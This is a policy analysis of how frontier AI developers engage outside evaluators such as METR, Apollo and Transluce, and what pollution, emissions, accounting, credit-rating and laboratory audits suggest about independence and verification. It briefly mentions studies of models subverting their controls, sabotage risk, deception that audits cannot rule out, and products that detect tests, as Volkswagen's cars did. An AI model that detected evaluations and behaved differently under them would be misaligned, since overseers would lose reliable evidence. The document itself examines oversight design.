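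OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

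These arrangements differ a good deal in depth, even when the evaluator is the same.

| Engagement | Time and staff | Access | Developer's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | A fairly light review | One internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| METR on AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks; about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |
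| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months; six staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved employees | May request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | May request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This safeguard takes little effort, and a regulator could require it of every evaluator because it reveals nothing confidential and makes refusals visible.

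Of these projects, Transluce's comes closest to calibrating the evaluators behind a safety metric. Its staff will see transcripts from earlier tests and can run some tests of their own on the same models, so they could relabel a sample of the transcripts and find out what OpenAI's tests miss. Six weeks would be enough time to produce a few hundred labels, but probably not enough to estimate separate error rates for every kind of misbehaviour.

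### Who chooses and pays

In all these cases the developer chose the evaluator. Most of the evaluators try to limit the resulting conflict of interest by refusing fees. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. Transluce isn't accepting payment either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

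An evaluator that refuses fees has no income to lose by publishing bad news, but it can still lose its access. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for conflicts of interest and for security and confidentiality risks. A company has good reasons to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but it could also use that power to keep out a stubborn critic.

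In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's reports in November, two months later, showed no reluctance to contradict Anthropic. They don't resolve the problem of revocation, because an evaluator that a developer can dismiss has to think about its next engagement, however honest it is.

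Commercial partners raise the more familiar problem of financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. It has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A joint programme of that size gives Accenture a large stake in the relationship, even if Anthropic's investment isn't a fee to Accenture. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

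Goodfire's role at OpenAI is even less independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessments, and compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help with debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count towards a requirement for independent verification.

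### Talking to employees

An evaluator can't always tell from a developer's records which ones are missing, but employees can point them out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar argument in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx believed that only two of OpenAI's four assessors could really talk to employees, and complained that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

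Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, it must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

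The rule on confirmation has some merit, because an employee can be mistaken and a company should be able to correct errors. The rule on unapproved employees is harder to defend, because an engineer who thinks a manager has hidden a bad result is unlikely to raise it with an evaluator who must first tell the company. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships as standards develop.

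Even employees on the list may hesitate to criticise their employer, and an evaluator can't easily tell what they have left out. A regulator could help by specifying what staff may tell a verifier and protecting those who stay within those limits. The state laws on audits mostly concern access to materials.

### Who decides what the public can read

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under two different sets of terms, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It asked for no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

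METR's longer project examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. This time METR had internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under the October terms. But Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

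So the evaluator who had seen little published an uncensored review, while the review from the evaluator who had seen a great deal was heavily redacted. This may be typical, because an outsider who sees training data and computing budgets will base conclusions on facts the company doesn't want competitors to know. Reading only what the company has already written up reveals few such secrets. A rule that required both deep access and full publication would probably achieve neither.

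METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

Members of the British Parliament wanted the unredacted report, but on 4 December 2026 White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it to the House of Commons business committee. White conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. When nobody else can see a verifier's evidence, its conclusions are about as hard to check as those of a developer that publishes only a headline rate. A second evaluator with the same access would help, as would an official with a legal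 right to read the full text.

OpenAI's terms are broadly similar, and it can ask for publication delays as well as redactions. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction because Apollo's argument for embedding rests partly on the dangers of internal use. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an oversight body that is part of the organisation under examination. The committee will also receive the full report.

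### Did developers change their conclusions?

Most published reviews did not overturn the developer's main conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one from METR. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, though its disagreement with part of the argument slightly reduced its confidence. It recommended more tests, better incident tracking and filtering of the training data.

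By March 2026 METR was reviewing drafts as well as finished reports. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and had read an unredacted copy. In another case, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on material from an earlier review. That material included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Publishing a review of each version is good practice because readers can see what the developer changed after the criticism.

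In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record since release suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text.

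A compliance audit might have missed all of this, because Anthropic had produced a risk report and reached a defensible conclusion. The miscounted answer is a small error, but an outsider could find it only by comparing the summary with the underlying responses.

METR had also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and the autumn assessment examined this possibility. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate relied on Anthropic's own version of a capability index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from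 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models. METR published this range, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis, though they can't repeat the work.

Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

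The public statement could have been true. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone explains a speed-up of about 1.8 times, which is below the threshold of two. But readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to that threshold or how unsure Anthropic had been, and only someone with both versions could point this out.

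The distinction mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the December letter to Parliament, White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the acceleration report's conclusions. Of these cases, this comes closest to a developer changing its position after an outside check, although the letter didn't concede that the models had crossed the threshold in July.

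METR's October review of OpenAI's internal monitoring showed that outsiders can find gaps a company has missed, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported.

### What developers want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three uses of third-party assessment in a report on its members' practices. Outsiders can confirm a developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or checking whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. They can test the robustness of a safety claim with their own methods. They can also supplement the developer's staff with expertise the developer lacks. METR's reviews of risk reports are confirmation, the outside tests of GPT-5 are closer to robustness testing, and Goodfire's work is mainly a supplement.

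The Forum says in its account of confirmation that assessors who repeat tests often find subtle problems, including biases in the scoring, and usually concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. Reviewing documents can't reveal errors in how the developer ran the tests, and the documents may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it does. By that reasoning, reviewing a risk report alone couldn't have established whether an automated judge had missed harmful answers.

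The Forum also says that outside assessment can complement a company's internal work but not replace it. That is reasonable, because insiders know their systems far better. But the Forum's members would decide when to bring in assessors and how much to let them examine, and a developer is under the most pressure to limit a check when it expects bad results. The Forum's report doesn't cover regulatory compliance assessments, so it offers little guidance on what checks a developer should have to accept.

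### Where the cases fall on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the lowest, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company's risks as a whole. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would carry out some of these audits, helped to write the report.

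The pre-release tests of o3 fit AAL-1 because the testers examined one model and depended heavily on what OpenAI gave them. METR's document reviews also fit AAL-1, even though they included private material, because METR mostly had to accept that the documents were accurate.

The eleven-week assessment at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 because METR could check claims against internal data and interviews instead of relying on a written summary. But METR studied only one question, and a full audit as Brundage and colleagues define it would also cover misuse, information security and harms to society such as addiction. OpenAI's pilots fall between the two levels. Apollo will follow models from training to internal use, which is broader than a test before release, but OpenAI selects the models, approves the employees and decides on requests for more.

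None of these engagements could rule out deception, which an audit at the top level, AAL-4, should be able to do. An evaluator who sees only the transcripts and models that a developer selects cannot be sure what else exists. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. METR published its judgement about Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July nearly four months after that date, by which time it had already reported on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

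A handful of cases also can't establish how well outside checks work across the industry. A developer that refuses an evaluator, or picks one who asks easy questions, is unlikely to produce a critical report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models since 2023. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated on 12 of them, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. The evidence on cooperation therefore comes mainly from two companies that were willing to be checked. The results of OpenAI's pilots are not yet available. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly what Apollo couldn't examine as an essential condition of the work. Apollo's reports will show whether that right is enough when OpenAI withholds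 something important.

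## Evidence from other industries that rely on outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators, as is normal in other industries. Factories hire the firms that measure their pollution, companies hire their accountants, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every market they knew of.

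Some industries that rely on outside checks have tried versions of the three requirements. The best evidence is on independent verification, from an experiment that changed who picks, pays and rechecks the auditor. The evidence on multiple evaluators is mixed, and there is little evidence that publishing evaluators' error rates makes the evaluators more accurate.

### What an evaluator gains by being lenient

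A company that can choose its evaluator has a reason to prefer one that will pass it. An evaluator who wants more work then gains from leniency, unless getting caught would cost more. Suppose a lenient verdict raises the chance of keeping a client by *d*, the client's future business is worth *V*, and an evaluator who is lenient gets caught with probability *p* and then loses *L*. Leniency pays when

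d × V > p × L

If a client is worth $2 million and leniency adds 10 percentage points to the chance of keeping it, the evaluator gains $200,000 on average. With a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh that gain. The incentive can matter even if the evaluator isn't corrupt. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

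In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Private garages in New York State carried out nearly all of them between 2007 and 2010, and drivers could choose any of the 10,981 licensed stations that served the public. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price.

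About 42% of cars came back to the same station the following year, and drivers whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return. Most stations also do repairs, which are worth far more than the test. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a Jeep that costs about $2,200 a year to service and repair, roughly half of which is gross profit. If the Jeep's owner had all its repairs done at the station that tested it, failing it would cost the station about $50 in expected yearly profit, which is more than either test fee.

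Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, one more competitor led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect is small compared with earlier estimates, also cited by Bennett and colleagues, that stations in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of such cars.

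Station locations were not random, and neighbourhoods with many stations might have had cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues adjusted for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood. The effect grew slightly. They found no such effect at stations that tested only their owner's fleet and so had no customers to lose, and no significant effect for luxury cars, whose owners shop around less. New stations, which need customers most, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones.

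The test protocol offers the most useful comparison for AI. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which are set again only after a good deal of driving. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Each competing station raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. Stations had the same reason to be lenient with both groups, but the stricter protocol made leniency harder. Similarly, an AI evaluator would have fewer ways to be lenient if a regulator fixed the judge, the rubric and the threshold in advance.

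The fixed price did not prevent leniency, because drivers still chose the garage. A standard fee could have the same weakness if developers choose among many licensed evaluators. The incentive to be lenient might even be stronger, since losing one driver makes little difference to a garage, while an evaluator may have only a handful of possible clients. However, AI evaluators often publish their reports, so other researchers can criticise them, which never happens with drivers' test certificates. But it is easier to prove that a garage cheated, because inspectors can test the car again, while two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

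### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, the factory hired an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its water and air. The rules looked fairly strict because no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

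Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half the factories in the new system and left the others in the old one. In the new system,

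- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of factories in the old system. The results allow a comparison of the two systems at one point in time, but not of the same factories before and after the reform.

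| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges' repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The old auditors had put 73% of their readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a factory looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range, and 59% above the limit. A regulator who receives many AI safety scores could look for a similar cluster just under a legal threshold.

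Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and a few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. J-PAL, a research network that promotes policy experiments, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

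The improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Factories cleaned up where an honest report would probably bring a serious penalty. An honest AI audit may likewise change little if the regulator does nothing with the result.

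Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. Their measurements covered only two years, and the colleges that did the rechecking might have begun to collude with auditors if the system had continued.

The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonuses may have contributed to the effect. When they began, auditors in the new system reported readings 0.26 standard deviations above the existing trend. But all of those auditors got the bonuses at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. About one in five factories in each group filed no audit in either year, and better auditors can't help at those factories.

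#### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator's leaders in 2012 approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and put the changes into effect in January 2015. J-PAL says software now assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor the officials can influence the choice.

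India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that the rules assign auditors at random and bar anyone with personal, financial or professional links to a project, including earlier consultancy work. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country also needs pooled fees and repeat audits. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in transparency and in how the rules divide authority. The rules are too new to show whether random assignment works as well without measures such as pooled fees and repeat audits.

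#### How far this applies to AI

Rechecking would be easier for AI than for pollution in one way. A factory's emissions can change between visits, but a model's stored answers stay the same, so a second rater can judge exactly what the first one judged. If an evaluator called 98% of a model's answers safe and a second team found only 90% of a random sample of those answers safe, the gap would be obvious.

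If two AI evaluation teams disagreed, it would be harder to tell who was right than in Gujarat's pollution audits. There, the auditors and the colleges that rechecked their work used the same standard methods and compared their readings with a numerical limit. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent, and people often disagree about borderline answers. A bonus for accuracy would therefore partly reward evaluators for guessing how the second team reads the rubric. A regulator could limit the bonus to clear cases, or use several raters and pay only for agreement with a strong majority.

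Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year, which was enough for a lottery. A regulator with only three or four qualified AI evaluators, some of which have worked for the developer, might have almost no choice. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and evaluators probably need such time to learn a frontier developer's systems.

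### Two accountants, one opinion

The joint audit is the closest example of a long-standing legal requirement for multiple evaluators. Two accounting firms divide a company's accounts between them, review each other's work and sign a single opinion. France requires this of many large companies. Denmark required it of every listed company from 1930 to 2005, according to *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, published by the International Federation of Accountants.

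Danish legislation in 2001 called the joint audit requirement an "unnecessary financial burden on companies". After its repeal, companies could still choose joint audits, but by 2015 none of the 100 largest listed companies did. This shows that companies didn't think a second auditor was worth the money. Investors may still have gained from one, because the company pays for the audit but much of the benefit goes to others.

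Researchers have tried to measure the benefit of joint audits using abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that its cash flow and ordinary business don't explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that managers are adjusting the figures, which a good auditor should restrain. Among listed non-financial Danish companies between 2002 and 2010, joint audits were associated with higher fees but no significant difference in abnormal accruals. *Joint Audit*, a review of the wider research by Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), found limited support for better quality and some support for higher costs.

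Denmark may have been a poor test of joint audits. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by the French audit regulator H2A, notes that Danish law had no specific rule on how the two firms should share the work. One firm could presumably do most of it while the other did little more than sign. *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*, a comparison of the two systems, reports that large audit networks also tried to get around the joint-audit rules in both countries in the 1980s. H2A oversees a profession that still does joint audits, so it has some reason to blame Danish law rather than joint audits themselves.

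The European Commission suggested joint audits across the EU in 2010, partly to give smaller accounting firms experience with large clients, but later dropped the idea. The cost of joint audits is still disputed. The CFO's *Joint audits* reports that audit firms play down the extra expense and that companies don't believe them.

An AI rule that required only that two organisations sign a report could easily repeat the Danish mistake, because one could run the tests while the other just read the summary. Several of the international AI testing exercises worked roughly like this, with one institute running the models for everyone. To get a second measurement, the rule would have to specify which tests both organisations must run separately.

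In other respects, the comparison is too pessimistic about AI. Joint auditors usually divide the accounts, so most transactions still get only one detailed check. Two automated judges can both score every answer, and the second costs little once the answers exist. The Danish evidence is therefore more relevant to hiring two evaluating organisations than to using two judges. It also relies on a quality measure that researchers can calculate for every company every year. Researchers have no such measure for AI evaluations, so it would be harder to tell whether a second organisation had improved them.

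### Credit ratings and competition for clients

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually picks and pays them. Their ratings of structured finance products (securities built from pools of mortgages or other loans) turned out to be badly wrong in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. A 2013 EU regulation therefore requires issuers of these products to get ratings from at least two agencies that are independent of each other.

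The issuer still chooses and pays both agencies. It can ask several for a provisional view and hire the two whose views are most favourable, just as an AI developer could try five judges and publish only the two most favourable results. Other EU rules require agencies to disclose which structured products they have looked at for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer didn't hire them. Investors can then ask why an agency that saw a product didn't rate it. A similar rule for AI would require each evaluator to disclose every engagement it began, including those the developer ended early.

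It is hard to tell how much the two-rating rule has improved accuracy, because the EU changed several other rules for agencies at the same time. There is more evidence on the agencies' incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

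In 2008, New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that issuers would have to pay up front. An agency would then earn something even if the issuer disliked its rating and went elsewhere. But it could still lose the issuer's next contract, so the agreement reduced the conflict of interest without removing it.

#### When a third agency grew

For a long time, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American rating industry, and legislators and regulators wanted more competition. A third agency, Fitch, then won a substantial share of the market. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, followed bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default.

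This fits the formula for leniency, since a borrower with a third option can more easily leave a strict agency. But Fitch's growth wasn't an experiment, so the industries where Fitch gained most may have differed in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeated the analysis, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

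The evidence on government debt ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient to win business. The tendency to inflate ratings weakened when regulators put more pressure on the agencies.

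A third agency gave borrowers someone else to hire, but if a rule assigned two evaluators to each developer, neither would have to compete for the work, so this isn't direct evidence against requiring two evaluators. It does suggest that a regulator shouldn't expect competition among licensed evaluators to make them stricter. The evidence from New York's garages suggests the same thing more clearly.

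Bond investors can catch a lenient credit rating by comparing it with bond prices, which give a separate estimate of risk every trading day, and with defaults, which occur every year. Regulators of catastrophic AI risk have neither check. If an AI evaluator says a model is very unlikely to help cause a disaster, years without one would be weak evidence that the evaluator was right. The comparison with credit ratings works better for everyday harms, such as bad advice to people in distress, because developers and regulators can count incidents after release.

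### Publishing an evaluator's record

Credit rating agencies already do something close to calibration disclosure. They publish the share of borrowers in each grade that later defaulted, and American and European rules now require such figures. If 1% of borrowers in one grade default within five years and 4% in the next grade down, the agency has at least ranked the two grades correctly. Outsiders can also see whether a grade has become riskier over time.

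Publishing default studies doesn't seem to have been enough to keep credit ratings accurate. The large agencies were already publishing them during the years when, according to Becker and Milbourn, their ratings got worse at predicting default. The structured ratings that failed in the crisis also came from agencies with long published records, but those records mostly covered other kinds of debt. An agency's accuracy on company bonds is weak evidence of its accuracy on mortgage securities, just as a judge's error rate on plain harmful answers is weak evidence of its error rate on hedged ones.

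The people who choose a credit rating agency may not want the most accurate one. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. AI developers who choose their own evaluators could likewise read the evaluators' published error rates and hire the one that misses the most harm. Calibration disclosure would help more if the regulator, or someone else who wants an accurate answer, chose the evaluator.

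#### Testing the testers

Clinical laboratories face a stricter check called proficiency testing, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. A US law of 1988 made this compulsory for many more laboratories, starting in 1994. It covers every laboratory that runs certain listed tests, apart from simple tests that the law exempts, according to *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* from CMS, the federal agency that regulates laboratories. By August 1995, 154,721 laboratories were registered under the law, according to *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples*, although not all of them had to take the proficiency tests.

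The American Proficiency Institute, a company that supplies the samples, compared results from 1994 and 2004 for its customers, mainly doctors' offices and small hospitals. Edson (2005) reports that accuracy on microbiology samples improved steadily from a low starting point, with 35% of laboratories failing one type of sample in 1994. Laessig, a pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, likewise concluded from the results of laboratories taking part for the first time in 1994 that the tests could improve performance.

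These trends have no comparison group. Laboratory equipment also improved over the decade, and some weak laboratories may have stopped offering tests they kept failing. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, found few signs that average performance had changed since licensed laboratories joined an earlier American programme, set up by a 1967 law. A report published by the US public health agency, CDC (2007), still included a section on how to get new evidence that proficiency testing works.

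Better evidence comes from what laboratories did after they failed a test. Westgard, which trains laboratory staff, cites a study in which laboratory directors investigated repeated failures. In half of the investigations, the directors found and corrected a technical problem, for example with an instrument or a method. Only 4.4% of the failures were due to the test's samples or format. So most of the failures reflected real problems in the laboratories, which could fix many of them once they knew.

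These figures are evidence about laboratories' accuracy, but none of them shows that patients or doctors moved to better laboratories. Most patients probably never see a laboratory's score. The benefit seems to come from forcing laboratories to fix problems and threatening to take away their licences. Similarly, regulators and developers might use a public table of AI judges' error rates to replace bad judges, even if hardly any customers read it.

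Laboratories can also improve their test scores without improving their ordinary work. CMS set a goal of improving laboratory accuracy and measured progress by its own figures on proficiency scores and enrolment. But a laboratory can give a test sample to its best technician or analyse it several times. An AI evaluator could similarly have its best staff label the answers it knew were part of a test. A test organiser could reduce this problem by mixing the test answers with ordinary work, which is easier to do with text than with blood samples.

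Of these cases, proficiency testing is probably the closest model for calibration disclosure. The AI version would use a held-back set of labelled answers. A high score would show that an evaluator can recognise harmful answers, but not that it can get a model to produce them. Laboratories don't face this second task because they are given their samples.

### Which remedies a regulator could borrow

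Assigning evaluators to developers addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because an evaluator can't win clients by being lenient if clients don't choose their evaluators. The Gujarat results support assignment as part of a package of reforms. The Illinois audit law lets developers choose and pay their auditors, as audited companies did under Gujarat's old system. If a full lottery isn't practical for AI, a regulator could let the developer reject one or two candidates for stated reasons and then pick at random from the rest.

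**Pooled fees** keep developers from using pay to reward or punish evaluators. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would pay evaluators from it at a set rate. Duflo and colleagues stress that the rate has to cover the cost of the work, or evaluators will skimp on it no matter who pays them. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't help, since an evaluator whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without doing better work.

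**Rotation** has a weaker record. Gujarat's old rules forced factories to change auditors after three years, yet 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. An auditor who knows a client will leave soon has to attract another, and a reputation for leniency would help. The EU requires companies to put their audit out to tender every 10 years and change auditors at least once every 20, according to The CFO. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. For AI, rotation would bring in new methods and new judges, which may be a better reason for it than independence. It would also waste some of the months an evaluator spends learning a developer's systems.

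Back-checks raise the chance of getting caught. In Gujarat, auditors who had recently been checked seemed to become more accurate even at factories still in the old system, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. New York's inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits of testing stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet stations facing more competition were still more lenient. The difference may be that the colleges that back-checked Gujarat's auditors measured the same pollutants again and compared the numbers. Checking an AI evaluator's paperwork would probably achieve less than relabelling a random fifth of its answers.

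An outside check fails if the product can detect it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine behaved. Any number of honest laboratories would have measured the same low emissions, but measurements taken on the road were more accurate. The equivalent for AI is to sample conversations from ordinary use, while protecting users' privacy, and score them in the same way as the test answers.

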